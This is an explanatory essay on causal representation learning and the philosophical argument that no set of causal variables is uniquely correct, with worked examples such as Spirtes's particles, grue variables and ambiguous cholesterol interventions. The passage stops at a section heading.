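# Learning causal variables that people can understand, and whether any set of variables is the correct one

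## Causal variables, concepts and learned representations

A causal model consists of a set of variables and an account of which variables directly influence which others. For example, epidemiologists draw an arrow from smoking to lung disease, and economists draw one from interest rates to investment. People can use such a model to predict what will happen if someone changes something, which they cannot do from correlations alone. Usually a person has chosen the variables before the analysis starts. But nobody has chosen them for a photograph, a page of text, a genome or the inside of a neural network, and the raw measurements are seldom things anyone would call causes.

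Causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning, tries to fill this gap by learning hidden variables from raw data, usually together with the causal relations among them. Many researchers in the field also hope that the learned variables will correspond to concepts, meaning properties that a person can recognise, name and reason with, such as the position of a box or the tone of a review. The learning can succeed even if the variables don't correspond to concepts.

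### A causal model with three variables

The standard formal tool is the structural causal model. It has one assignment for each variable:

$$X_i := f_i(PA_i, U_i)$$

Here $PA_i$ stands for the direct causes, or "parents", of $X_i$, $U_i$ is a noise term covering whatever the model leaves out, and the function $f_i$ is the mechanism that produces $X_i$ from its parents and the noise. The equation uses ":=" instead of "=" because the relation runs one way, so solving for a parent does not make $X_i$ a cause of that parent. Drawing an arrow from each parent to $X_i$ gives the model's graph. Most work assumes that the graph has no loops and that the noise terms are independent of one another.

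Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, use an example with two genes that correlate equally well with some bodily trait. Knocking out one gene changes the trait and knocking out the other does nothing. A version with easy arithmetic has a regulator Z, a gene B and the trait Y, each measured as a departure from its average:

$$Z := U_Z, \qquad B := Z + U_B, \qquad Y := 2Z + U_Y$$

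Each noise term is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The graph is B ← Z → Y, with no arrow between the gene and the trait.

Suppose a biologist looks through the records for cells in which B happens to equal 2. High B is evidence of high Z. Half the variance of B comes from Z, so the best guess for Z is 1, and the expected value of Y is 2. Now suppose the biologist forces B to 2 with a gene-editing tool. This is an intervention: a change made from outside to one or more variables, leaving the other mechanisms as they were. In the model, the line for B becomes B := 2 and the arrow into B disappears. Z stays where it was, so the expected value of Y is 0. The notation do(B = 2) marks the difference:

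$$E[Y \mid B=2] = 2, \qquad E[Y \mid do(B=2)] = 0$$

The two calculations differ in a single term. Writing both as averages over the possible values of Z (as sums, for simplicity),

$$P(Y \mid B=b) = \sum_z P(z \mid b)\,P(Y \mid z,b)$$

$$P(Y \mid do(B=b)) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(Y \mid z,b)$$

Observing a value of B gives evidence about Z, so the probability of z becomes $P(z \mid b)$. It stays $P(z)$ when the biologist sets B, because the value then depends only on the biologist's decision.

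For the other gene, A, let A be pure noise with variance 2, and let Y := A + noise with variance 3. The pair (A, Y) then has exactly the same joint distribution as the pair (B, Y): variances of 2 and 5, covariance of 2. But forcing A to 2 does raise the expected trait to 2. No quantity of passively collected data on one gene and the trait could tell a biologist which of the two situations holds. (Interventions can also be "soft". A drug that weakens the regulator's effect on B changes the mechanism for B without fixing its value.)

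Two assumptions connect a graph to patterns in data. Under the causal Markov condition, each variable, given its direct causes, is independent of every variable it does not directly or indirectly affect. In the example, this requires B and Y to be independent given Z. Under faithfulness, the data contain no independences beyond those the Markov condition implies. Faithfulness fails when influences cancel. For instance, a drug that raises blood pressure by one route and lowers it equally by another would look unrelated to blood pressure.

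### When nobody supplies the variables

Causal discovery infers the causal graph from data, usually assuming that the variables are already given. In *Causal Representation Learning*, a university lecture, Magliacane (2026) starts with a small table with three labelled columns, one of them GDP. The algorithm returns the graphs that fit the table, often more than one, because graphs such as X → Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z imply the same independences. Magliacane then replaces the table with images and asks what to do when nobody observes the causal variables directly.

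A digital image is also a row of numbers, one per pixel, so in principle someone could run the same algorithm on it. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, explain that this would be a poor idea because intervening on a single pixel generally means nothing in practice, and because a pixel has no steady meaning from one image to the next. The spot that shows an object in one picture shows background in another. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, illustrate a further problem with an example in which a robot hand moves one finger and a cube falls. A description of the scene by positions changes very little, but a description by pixels changes a great deal, and a change of lighting or camera angle may alter every pixel at once.

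Words pose a similar problem, because the seventh word of one document has no particular relation to the seventh word of the next. Even the same word can mean different things. For example, "cold" may refer to a temperature or a discomfort, or be used as a metaphor.

Neurons in an artificial network are easier to manipulate, since a researcher can set any of them to any value and observe the effect, but a single neuron may not be a sensible unit. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish a network's raw activations from a representation of them, meaning a change of coordinates, possibly learned, that may make structure easier to see. Genes are an intermediate case. Editing tools can target one gene at a time, so the gene variables above were reasonable enough. But the activity of many genes rises and falls together,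 and Moran and Aragam suggest treating such a group, a "gene programme", as one causal variable.

The usual formal picture supposes that a few hidden causal variables $z = (z_1, \dots, z_n)$ produce the many observed numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$:

$$x = g(z), \qquad n \ll d$$

The unknown function g is called the mixing function. In Magliacane's example, the hidden variables are the positions of three robot fingers and three boxes, and g turns those positions into sensor readings such as an image. Researchers commonly assume that two different states never yield the same observation, so g has an inverse that recovers z. The task is then to learn the variables (through this inverse), the graph over them, and the mechanisms.

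Schölkopf and colleagues named this project and set out its programme in a 2021 paper. They define it as "the discovery of high-level causal variables from low-level observations", and their motive was mainly practical. Machine learning does well when new data resemble the training data but can fail badly when they do not. For example, a vision system trained on cows in pastures may fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Schölkopf and colleagues argue that the world consists of mechanisms that can change separately, so a model whose parts match those mechanisms would need to adjust only a few parts in a new setting.

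In their example, the distribution of weather stations' altitudes differs between Austria and Switzerland, but altitude should affect temperature in nearly the same way in both countries. If the joint distribution is written as P(altitude) × P(temperature | altitude), the second factor therefore carries over from one country to the other. Neither factor has to carry over if it is written as P(temperature) × P(altitude | temperature). They generalise this into the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which is that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in a few causal mechanisms rather than all of them at once.

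They also sketch an architecture in which an encoder network turns an image into values for the noise terms, a structural causal model turns those into causal variables, and a decoder turns the variables back into an image. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. They acknowledge that infinitely many choices of hidden variables reconstruct the images equally well, so extra assumptions or richer data are needed to narrow the choice.

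The paper is a review and a research agenda, and it aims for less than the formula x = g(z) may suggest. According to the paper, fully recovering the hidden system will often be an unreasonable goal, and variables that support the causal statements required by some set of tasks would be enough. The paper also says that the right level of detail depends on those tasks and on which interventions someone can perform. The field's founding document therefore already contains two answers about whether a set of variables is correct, that the variables exist behind g and can be recovered, and that they depend partly on what people want to do.

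### Variables and arrows depend on each other

In a lecture, Magliacane divides the work into two tasks, learning the variables and learning the arrows between them, but warns that in general nobody can do them separately. This is because a graph exists only over a chosen set of variables, and a different choice can give a different graph for the same system.

For the weather stations, let A be altitude in kilometres and T temperature in degrees, and suppose T := 15 − 6A + U, with U independent of A. The graph is A → T. Now suppose we replace temperature with the anomaly D = T − 15 + 6A, which is how much warmer or colder a station is than expected for its altitude. D equals U, so it is independent of altitude and the new graph has no arrow. The stations haven't changed, and T can still be computed exactly from A and D. We call one set of variables a redescription of another when each set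 can be computed exactly from the other.

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen make the general point that one can rewrite any structural causal model without loops so that every variable is a function of the noise terms alone. This gives the same distribution, but it no longer naturally supports interventions on the original variables. In the station example, "set the temperature to 20" is a simple instruction in terms of A and T, but in terms of A and D it becomes "set the anomaly to 5 + 6A", a different value for each altitude. Someone who heats greenhouses will prefer to use temperature, while a climatologist comparing stations may well prefer the anomaly.

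The choice of variables also depends on the graph, since researchers often judge a set of variables by the graph it yields. They prefer variables whose graph has few arrows, whose mechanisms stay the same across settings and whose interventions each act on one variable. These preferences are sensible, but counting arrows is not enough to choose the variables, because it would always favor the anomaly over temperature. In practice, methods avoid the circularity by using outside information: restrictions on the functions involved, pairs of images in which only some factors change, records of interventions, or the order of events in time.

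### Fixed, causal, understood

Discussions of learned variables tend to conflate three questions: whether the data determine the variables, whether the variables are causal, and whether a person understands them. Answering yes to one does not answer the other two.

Variables are identifiable if the data determine them up to harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling. Identifiability is easy to overlook because a model can perform impressively without it. Moran and Aragam contrast generating data with understanding it: two models with entirely different internal variables can produce equally realistic images, so the realism is not evidence for either set. They also distinguish identifying the variables from identifying the causal graph, since neither guarantees the other.

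According to *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), *causal* representation learning also requires the identified factors to behave as variables in a causal model, with predictable responses to interventions. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) use a dialogue between two invented researchers to show that this is hard to check by experiment. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that brings B to 5, and A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries other actions until one leaves A unchanged, and she declares her model confirmed. But she would have accepted only an action that left A unchanged, so her prediction would have come true whether A caused B or B caused A. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under a rule like Sofia's,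 every model that fits the data collected without intervening passes every test.

The solution is to decide in advance which actions in the world count as which interventions in the model. Under Jørgensen and colleagues' definition, a representation is therefore causal only relative to a set of interventions and a rule for matching actions to them. They conclude that there is no unique causal representation, whereas Magliacane says in a lecture that the learning problem has infinitely many solutions but only one is causal. Jørgensen and colleagues also point out that a representation that always equals zero trivially satisfies their definition, so being causal is not enough to make variables useful.

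A proof of identifiability also does not make the model's predictions valid. Trusting them for actions outside the training data requires further assumptions about those actions. This matters for work on language models, because developers who want to make a model more honest can train it on human ratings or on a written set of principles, and there is no shared convention for deciding whether these are two ways of performing one intervention or two different interventions.

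Identifying a hidden variable is different from understanding it. The two are easy to confuse because causal representation learning usually assumes at the outset that a person could interpret the hidden variables. Joshi and colleagues argue that features inside a language model may be perfectly interpretable without being unique or identifiable. They note that automatic scores of how well a verbal description fits a feature can be high even for random structure.

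It also doesn't follow that people will understand a variable because the data fix it. One of their examples is a method that learns from pairs of texts and provably recovers whatever varies between them. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the method will recover a variable that matches neither word. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) argues that even when the data fix a continuous hidden variable, its values have no stable meaning because the scale is arbitrary, so a value of 3 might be a lot or a little. The paper instead proposes variables with a limited set of separate values. That removes the arbitrary scale, but a person still has to recognise what category 2 is. There may be no existing word for some of what a network has learned, and Joshi and colleagues expect that people will have to coin new ones.

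## The argument that no set of causal variables is uniquely correct

You can calculate a weather station's anomaly from its altitude and temperature, or its temperature from its altitude and anomaly. Do the causal facts make one of these pairs of variables the correct one? Spirtes (2007), in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, worked out how translating a causal model into new variables changes it. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, took this result to suggest that no set of causal variables is "correct", and extended it to a wider class of models.

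The argument has three premises:

1. Anyone who can describe a system in one set of variables can redescribe it in another set without losing anything.
2. After translation, the two descriptions predict the same effects for the same actions.
3. Nothing in the theory of causal models (the equations, the graphs, the definition of an intervention, the Markov and faithfulness assumptions) favours one description over the other.

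If all three are true, no set of variables is uniquely correct as far as causal theory goes. Something outside the theory, such as physics or the equipment in a laboratory, might still settle the choice. Spirtes's conclusion is more cautious than Eberhardt's reading of it. Spirtes usually puts "right" and "wrong" in quotation marks when describing variables, and concludes that the "wrong" ones make causal inference much harder.

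### Two particles, described twice

Spirtes imagines a population of pairs of particles. The particles in a pair have positions $P_1$ and $P_2$ along a line, and each stays where it is unless someone moves it:

$$P_1[t] := P_1[t-1], \qquad P_2[t] := P_2[t-1]$$

Across the population, the starting positions are independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. Moving one particle never affects the other, so the causal graph has no arrow between them. Now define two new variables:

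$$C = 2P_1 + P_2, \qquad D = P_1 + 2P_2$$

This loses nothing, because the positions are recoverable:

$$P_1 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2C - D), \qquad P_2 = \tfrac{1}{3}(2D - C)$$

The positions persist, so C and D do too, and the new graph also has no arrow between them. But the statistics change. C and D each have variance 4 + 1 = 5, and their covariance is 2 + 2 = 4, so their correlation is 0.8.

Suppose a pair has $P_1 = 2$ and $P_2 = 3$, so that C = 7 and D = 8. Someone moves the first particle to 0 and doesn't touch the second. This is an intervention on only one of the position variables, but it is an intervention on both C and D, because C drops to 3 and D to 6. The matching intervention on C and D also differs from pair to pair. If the second particle had been at 5, moving the first to 0 would have set C to 5 and D to 10.

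The same thing happens in the other direction. Start again from C = 7 and D = 8, and set C to 4 while holding D at 8. By the formulas above, the first particle must go from 2 to 0 and the second from 3 to 4, so an intervention on C alone moves both particles. (Spirtes's own example takes C from 1 to 0 with D held at 3. The positions then go from −1/3 and 5/3 to −1 and 2. The paper prints −5/3 and 13/3 as the starting positions, which is a slip.)

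So whether an action changes one variable or several depends on which other variables are in the description. "Set C to 4" has no definite meaning until we know which variable is paired with C. With D held fixed, the first particle ends up at 0. If we pair C with $P_2$ instead and hold $P_2$ at 3, the first particle ends up at 0.5.

The second premise holds in this example. After the first action, the particles stay at 0 and 3 in one description, and C and D stay at 3 and 6 in the other. These predictions are the same once translated, but there are other ways to compare causal models. *Equivalent Causal Models* (2020) treats two models as equivalent when they agree on the essential causal information that their common variables can express. That criterion is of little use here because the two descriptions share no variables.

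### From one arrow to a loop

The particles are a gentle case because neither description has an arrow between its variables. Spirtes's next example starts with one:

$$A[t] := e_A, \qquad B[t] := 3A[t-1] + e_B$$

The noise terms $e_A$ and $e_B$ are independent, each have variance 1, and stay constant over time. The system settles within two steps at $A = e_A$ and $B = 3A + e_B$, and its graph is A → B.

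Apply the same recipe as before, C = 2A + B and D = A + 2B. Since 3A = 2C − D, we can write the next values of C and D in terms of their present values:

$$C[t] := 2C[t-1] - D[t-1] + e_C$$

$$D[t] := 4C[t-1] - 2D[t-1] + e_D$$

Here $e_C = 2e_A + e_B$ and $e_D = e_A + 2e_B$. Once the system has settled, the time labels no longer matter, and we can solve each equation for the variable on its left:

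$$C := D - e_C, \qquad D := \tfrac{4}{3}C + \tfrac{1}{3}e_D$$

The single arrow has become a loop, so C and D now depend on each other. The new noise terms are also correlated, again with covariance 4. To check the algebra, we can set $e_A = 1$ and $e_B = 0$. Then A = 1 and B = 3, so C = 5 and D = 7, and these values satisfy both equations.

A disturbance is multiplied by 4/3 each time it goes round the loop. On the usual reading of such equations, in which each variable keeps responding to the other, the values would grow without limit. But we know the system settles almost at once, because A and B do. Spirtes points out that some sensible systems therefore have no counterpart under the usual reading.

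A researcher who measured C and D would have had difficulty in 2007. Spirtes knew of reliable algorithms for graphs with loops and for graphs with correlated noise, but none for graphs with both. According to the abstracts on Caltech's *causal & statistical inference* page, Hyttinen, Hoyer, Eberhardt and Järvisalo published a procedure in 2013 that allows both loops and hidden common causes, and a 2014 version could handle up to seven observed variables.

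### Linear models in general, and "grue"

A sceptic might suspect that the examples work only because of their convenient numbers. Eberhardt's extension removes that suspicion for linear models. Write the system in matrix form, with a vector of variables x, a matrix B of direct effects and a vector of noise terms e. Then choose any invertible matrix T and define y = Tx:

$$x = Bx + e \quad\Longrightarrow\quad y = (TBT^{-1})\,y + Te$$

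The new system is also linear, and there are infinitely many choices of T. Eberhardt notes that the new matrix of effects has the same eigenvalues as the old one. The eigenvalues determine whether a system settles down, so if the original description has an equilibrium, the translated one does too. The only remaining step is to solve each equation for its own variable, as we did with the loop, because linear models by convention don't let a variable cause itself directly.

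Eberhardt acknowledges that the analysis assumes the noise stays fixed while the system settles, and doesn't know whether the result holds for models that draw fresh noise at every step. The analysis also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the system settles again after every intervention, which isn't guaranteed when there is feedback. In the loop above, for example, if someone holds C at 0 and there is no noise, D doubles and changes sign at every step instead of settling.

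The title refers to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's 1955 book *Fact, Fiction and Forecast*. Call something "grue" if it is green and people have observed it before some future date, or if it is blue and they haven't. All the emeralds anyone has seen are both green and grue, so why should we expect those first seen after that date to be green rather than blue? We can't dismiss "grue" as artificial just because its definition mentions observation. If we take "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue if observed by the date, otherwise green) as the basic words, the definition of "green" has to mention observation too. C and D have the same kind of symmetry with the positions, since $P_1$ is as much a mixture of C and D as they are of $P_1$ and $P_2$.

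The comparison with Goodman's puzzle is imperfect. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different things about emeralds nobody has seen yet, whereas the two descriptions of the particles are equivalent once translated. They lead to different predictions only when people add an expectation without translating it, such as that a new action will probably change just one variable. A person who thinks in positions will then expect an untried action on $P_1$ not to change $P_2$, and a person who thinks in C and D will expect an untried action on C not to change D. In this case the comparison is close, because the two people predict different results for the next experiment.

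In *Gruesome Counterfactuals*, Warren (2021) describes one of the most popular answers to the puzzle, which is that an observed green emerald would still have been green if nobody had observed it, but would not have been grue. The causal version would be that $P_1$ keeps its value when someone changes $P_2$, while C does not. This is true, but C keeps its value when someone changes D, while $P_1$ does not, so the answer works only if we already have a reason to care more about changes to $P_2$ than changes to D.

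### Local actions

Perhaps the reason is that people can push a particle but not C. Spirtes gives a careful version of this reply. The particles are in separate places, so moving one takes a single action in one place. Changing C while holding D fixed requires moving both particles at the same moment, and how far each must move depends on where the other is. A mechanism that did this reliably would have to send a signal faster than light. Spirtes allows that this might make $P_1$ and $P_2$ the right variables.

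The physics may not establish even that much. Since the particles stay where they are, an experimenter could measure both beforehand, calculate the two movements and set a timer next to each particle. Nothing would then need to travel between the particles at the moment of the change.

Spirtes has two other objections. The first is that a causal model's prediction for "set C to 4" applies even if nobody can do this reliably, or if it happens by accident. The actions people really take, such as passing a law or giving someone a drug, are complicated, and usually nobody knows in advance which single variable they change, if they change only one. A drug might well act on total cholesterol rather than on either of the two kinds of cholesterol that make it up. The second objection is that properties outside physics rarely occupy separate places. GDP and inflation belong to the same economy, and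 IQ and authoritarianism can belong to the same person. Similarly, the tone and topic of a review are in the same words.

I think... the reply does succeed wherever people know independently what their actions do.

 It does so by bringing in a fact about those actions that the causal model didn't contain, so the third premise survives.

### Independent causes

C and D have a correlation of 0.8, but neither causes the other and they have no common cause. The positions can't be a common cause, because causes in Spirtes's models come before their effects, and C is a function of the particles' positions at the same moment. The Markov condition requires causally unconnected variables to be independent. The positions satisfy this condition and C and D apparently don't, which looks like the kind of asymmetry that the third premise denies. Badly defined variables can also cause mistakes in causal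 inference, as Casini, Moneta and Capasso illustrate in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*.

Spirtes answers that the correlation comes from how the population started out, and that the equations preserve it. Researchers already draw a double-headed arrow between two variables when something outside the model makes them correlated. They usually have a hidden common cause in mind, but Spirtes argues that redescribing a system with different variables can have the same effect. If we allow such arrows, a version of the Markov condition holds again after translation. Spirtes states this as a theorem for linear models with normal noise and conjectures that it extends to non-linear ones. But allowing these arrows has a serious drawback, because in linear models with normal noise, a correlation between two variables would then be no evidence of whether they are causally related.

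Someone could refuse to pay and insist on independent variables. This rules out C and D, but it doesn't single out the positions. Consider their sum and difference:

$$S = P_1 + P_2, \qquad R = P_1 - P_2$$

The covariance of S and R is the variance of $P_1$ minus the variance of $P_2$, which is 0. For normal variables like these, zero covariance means that S and R are independent. So S and R pass the test as well as the positions do, and so do infinitely many other pairs.

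This depends on the normal distribution. Suppose instead that each position were spread evenly between −1 and 1. A sum close to 2 would then mean that both particles were close to 1, so their difference would be close to 0, and S and R would no longer be independent. With non-normal noise, requiring independence can narrow the choice of variables a great deal, and some identifiability theorems rely on this. The options are also limited for two binary variables, because there are only 24 ways to relabel their four joint states.

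Even so, which variables are independent depends on how the particles were initially placed. If someone had placed them so that C and D started out independent, the same test would have selected C and D, even though the particles would have responded to every push in the same way.

### Simplicity

A → B is simpler than a loop with correlated noise, and Spirtes's conclusion is largely about this difference. The "wrong" variables tend to produce more arrows and more loops, and the algorithms that can handle such graphs are slower and less informative. Translation can also create independences that the new graph doesn't imply, which violates faithfulness. Eberhardt considers whether a preference for simpler systems could help select the variables.

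Having fewer arrows is a good reason to work with one description rather than another, but a poor test of which one is correct. The positions tie with their sum and difference, since both pairs are independent and neither has an arrow. When one description does have fewer arrows, it may not be the one that the reply was meant to defend. If we chose by counting arrows, we would reject A → B in favour of A and B − 3A, which have no arrow between them once the system has settled. We would also reject temperature in favour of the anomaly.

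### Which actions count as interventions

In the dialogue by Jørgensen and colleagues, the measurements of A and B have mean 0, variances of 1 and 2, and a covariance of 1. If A causes B, setting B to 5 should leave A with mean 0 and variance 1. If B causes A, the same action should give A a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5. Sofia, who draws the arrow from A to B, dismissed every action that went against it, so experiments could not settle the direction for her, though many people would expect them to.

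Sofia dismissed one attempt because it changed A. That attempt made A equal to 1, which neither model predicts. A colleague who believed that B causes A could dismiss the attempt that Sofia accepted, and keep sending Omar back until A had a mean of 2.5.

Jørgensen and colleagues describe a system only by a set of possible actions and the distribution of measurements that each one produces, without assuming that a causal model generated the data. An "interpretation" is a rule that lists, for each action, the interventions it counts as. A model is valid if its predictions are right for every action that counts as an intervention. The rule has to exclude some models, because if each action changes something, some causal model will always reproduce the effects of all the actions, and with more than one variable, several will. They present this as a generalisation of Eberhardt's point.

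They then list some properties that a reasonable rule might have:

- **D1.** If an action produces exactly the distribution that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- **D2.** An action doesn't count as two interventions for which the model makes different predictions.
- **D3.** Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the modeller has listed.
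- **D4.** An action that creates dependences which the graph rules out doesn't count as an intervention.

Together, these make the model impossible to refute, although each sounds harmless on its own. To see why, suppose that an action changes the distribution of the variables and counts as some intervention d. By D4, the resulting distribution is compatible with the graph, so the model predicts exactly this distribution for some intervention b, perhaps one that changes every mechanism in the model. If we add b to the list, the action counts as b by D1 and still counts as d by D3. By D2, the model must then make the same prediction for d as for b. So the prediction for d was correct, and it would have been correct whatever the action had done.

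In the attempt that Sofia dismissed, b is "set A to 1 and B to 5". Because the action counts as b, it can't also count as "set B to 5", so the result doesn't refute Sofia's model. By the same reasoning, the model with the arrow reversed isn't refuted either.

### Rules under which a model can fail

A researcher can avoid the circularity only by giving up at least one of the four properties. Jørgensen and colleagues examine several ways to do this, and each has a drawback.

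Giving up D2 allows a rule that counts any action that sets B to 5 as "set B to 5", even if the action also changes other things. Under this rule, the attempt that Sofia dismissed counts, and it refutes her model. This is awkward because, in the dialogue, Sofia is supposed to be right about the arrow and Omar merely clumsy. The rule works well if every available action changes a single mechanism, but if some actions change several, it can lead us to reject models that most people would want to keep.

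The rule can even favour a reversed arrow. Suppose that $Z_1$ is a fair coin, and that $Z_2$ comes up 1 with probability 0.6 when $Z_1$ is 1 and 0.4 when it is 0. The arrow runs from $Z_1$ to $Z_2$. Suppose also that the only way to set $Z_2$ to 1 gives $Z_1$ a 0.6 chance of being 1, and that the other available actions are arranged in a similar way. Under this rule, the model $Z_1 \to Z_2$ fails and the model $Z_2 \to Z_1$ passes every test. Jørgensen and colleagues say that they fine-tuned the actions to get this result, and mention a proposal that the absence of such fine-tuning is part of what makes a model causal.

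Another rule drops D1 and allows only interventions that cut a variable off completely from its causes. Under this rule, a model can fail if an action sets one variable outright and also changes how another responds to its causes.

A third approach, which gives up both D1 and D2, counts only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention. If a study pays people to smoke and they also take up rigorous exercise, most of us would say it no longer measures the effect of smoking, and this rule would explain why. But someone has to define "simplest", and whether a model is right can depend on the definition even when the data and the possible actions stay the same. In one example, a figure can go to any of six spots, numbered 1 to 3 on the left and 4 to 6 on the right. The odd spots carry a reward of +1 and the even ones −1. A model with the single arrow "side → reward" implies that going left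 earns +1 two times out of three. The model is right if the simplest way to go left is to pick one of the three left-hand spots at random. But if the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, the figure always goes to spot 2 and gets −1, so the model is wrong.

Jørgensen and colleagues also construct rules by giving up D3 or D4. They don't expect the rule without D3 to be useful, and the rule without D4 can refute only models that leave out at least one possible arrow.

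This is why their definition of a causal representation is relative to a set of interventions and an interpretation. It requires only that some causal model over the variables predict correctly whenever an action counts as one of the interventions, so the representation doesn't have to match any true hidden variables.

### The particles again

Spirtes's particle example illustrates what the 2025 result adds to the older argument. The particles can be described by their positions or by the sum and difference of those positions, and passive data cannot distinguish the two descriptions. Under the rule used here, an action counts as an intervention on a variable whenever it gives that variable the stated distribution, whatever else it does.

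Suppose people can only move one particle at a time. Moving the first particle 3 units in every pair raises the average of S by 3, so it counts as an intervention on S. The model with S and R predicts that the average of R will stay at 0, but that average also rises by 3, so the model fails. The model with positions passes. Now suppose the particles sit on a tray, and people can only slide the tray or move the particles equal distances in opposite directions. Sliding the tray 3 units counts as an intervention on $P_1$. The model with positions predicts that $P_2$ won't change, but it does, so this model fails and the model with S and R passes. If people can do all of these things, both models fail.

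Whether a model passes depends on the rule as much as on the actions. Both models pass with every action just described if we instead use the rule that an intervention must cut a variable off from its causes but can act on several variables at once. Under Sofia's rule, they would pass with any action.

Spirtes had already noticed that a causal graph makes an empirical claim only if the action someone takes is "a manipulation of the right kind". Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this claim is empty if we use the model itself to determine which kind is right. This strengthens the third premise, because the formal definition of an intervention can't even determine the direction of an arrow between two given variables, let alone which variables to use.

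This result doesn't strengthen the conclusion in the same way. Spirtes and Eberhardt translate the actions along with the variables, so neither description can do worse than the other. Once someone fixes the actions and the rule in advance, one description can fail where another succeeds, as the particles on the tray show. Several may still succeed, so the result doesn't restore a unique answer either. In most sciences, experimental protocols and shared background knowledge fix the rule without anyone stating it. Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that such a consensus exists for learned variables. They make an exception for the individual neurons of an artificial network, because the network's wiring is a causal model and it is clear what it means to set a neuron to a value.

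Halpern and Hitchcock, in *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), hold that nature provides no uniquely correct set of variables, but that people can have good grounds for defending some choices and criticising others. The two claims are compatible. For example, an experiment can show that the sum and difference are a better choice than the positions for someone who can only slide the tray.

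## Criteria for preferring one set of variables to another

In *Actual causation and the art of modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock argue that some choices of variables are better than others, because a bad choice can make the equations contradict one another, mispredict the result of an intervention, or fail to express a difference that matters.

In 2016, James Woodward, a philosopher who explains causation in terms of manipulation, proposed criteria for choosing variables. Some apply to a single variable, such as the requirement that its values exclude one another. Others concern how variables relate to each other. McDonald's *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims* gives stability and proportionality as examples of this second kind. Stability means that a causal relation continues to hold when background conditions change. Proportionality means that changes in the cause correspond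 to changes in the effect.

### Values and combinations

Halpern and Hitchcock describe a careless camper who will go camping in June unless there is a forest fire in May. If he goes, he will leave a campfire burning and start a forest fire. Let C be 1 if he goes, and let F be 1 if there is a fire at some time. Then we need both

$$C := 1 - F, \qquad F := C$$

and these have no solution, because a camper who goes causes the fire that would have kept him at home. A single variable with three values (no fire, fire in May, fire in June) isn't much better. It implies that starting a fire in June would make him go camping at the beginning of the month. The problem disappears if we use one variable for May and another for June.

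Variables in the same set also shouldn't be logically related. Suppose one variable records whether Martha says "hello" and another whether she says it loudly. Nobody can set the first to "no" and the second to "yes", so the model contains an intervention that makes no sense. Two variables for a train, "on the left track" and "on the right track", have the same defect. Halpern and Hitchcock would replace them with "left track blocked" and "right track blocked", since either, both or neither can be true.

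The opposite mistake is to treat things that can happen together as different values of one variable. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, a variable with the values "Suzy's rock hits" and "Billy's rock hits" leaves out the possibilities that both rocks hit and that neither does.

The number of values a variable needs depends on what else is in the model. If a stuck door opens only with a solid push, a variable with two values, "solid push" and "no solid push", is enough to explain whether it opens. But if any push sets off a burglar alarm, the variable needs a third value to distinguish an ordinary push from no push.

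These rules exclude badly built sets of variables, but they don't rule out the linear redescriptions of the two particles. Either particle can have any position regardless of where the other is, and the same is true of the sum and difference of their positions.

### Total cholesterol

A variable can have sensible values and still be a poor cause. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines imagine researchers who link high total cholesterol to heart disease and recommend diets that lower it. The researchers don't know that the total combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. In the invented figures, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently. The total is medium when exactly one of them is high.

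| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Heart disease risk, first case | Heart disease risk, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| high | low | medium | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| high | high | high | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In the first case, the risk in the whole population is

$$0.48(0.4) + 0.32(0.8) + 0.12(0.1) + 0.08(0.3) = 0.484$$

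Suppose a doctor wants to set everyone's total to medium. A treatment that produces low HDL and high LDL gives a risk of 0.8, and one that produces high HDL and low LDL gives a risk of 0.1. Setting the total to medium is therefore an ambiguous intervention, because there are several ways to do it, with different effects. In passive data, the risk among people whose total is already medium is about 0.61, because nearly three quarters of them have high LDL. That is a good prediction for someone picked at random from this group, but not for someone given either treatment.

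A randomised trial wouldn't reveal the problem. If everyone in the trial took the same drug, the researchers would get a single figure for the risk, perhaps 0.1, and couldn't tell from the results that another drug could produce the same total and a risk of 0.8. Spirtes and Scheines consider it misleading to report one figure by itself. They suggest reporting the whole range, answering "can't tell", or assigning probabilities to the different ways of producing the change.

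In the second case, only total cholesterol matters for heart disease. The risk at a medium total is 0.3 whichever part is high, so the doctor doesn't need to know how a drug works to predict its effect on heart disease. But in the example HDL also causes "disease 1", which affects 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of the rest, so setting the total to medium still has an ambiguous effect on disease 1. Whether the total is a sound causal variable therefore depends on the outcome.

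This creates a problem for causal discovery. In the second case, heart disease is independent of HDL and LDL once we know the total, but only because two of the risks in the table are equal. The graph doesn't imply that independence. Faithfulness therefore rules out the situation in which the total is a good variable, so Spirtes and Scheines have to modify it. They find that data on the total, heart disease and two other diseases can reveal the total's effect on heart disease, even if the researcher allows for ambiguous interventions, though in the first case the answer is still "can't tell".

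The forum post *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* generalises the lesson to say that a high-level variable is good if setting it to a given value has the same effect however this is done at the lower level. LDL has to pass this test too, which it does if all the arrangements of molecules that produce a given LDL level have the same effect on the heart. The post acknowledges that this could lead to a regress, with each lower level needing the same test, and suggests stopping at a model whose interventions people already trust.

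### Two switches

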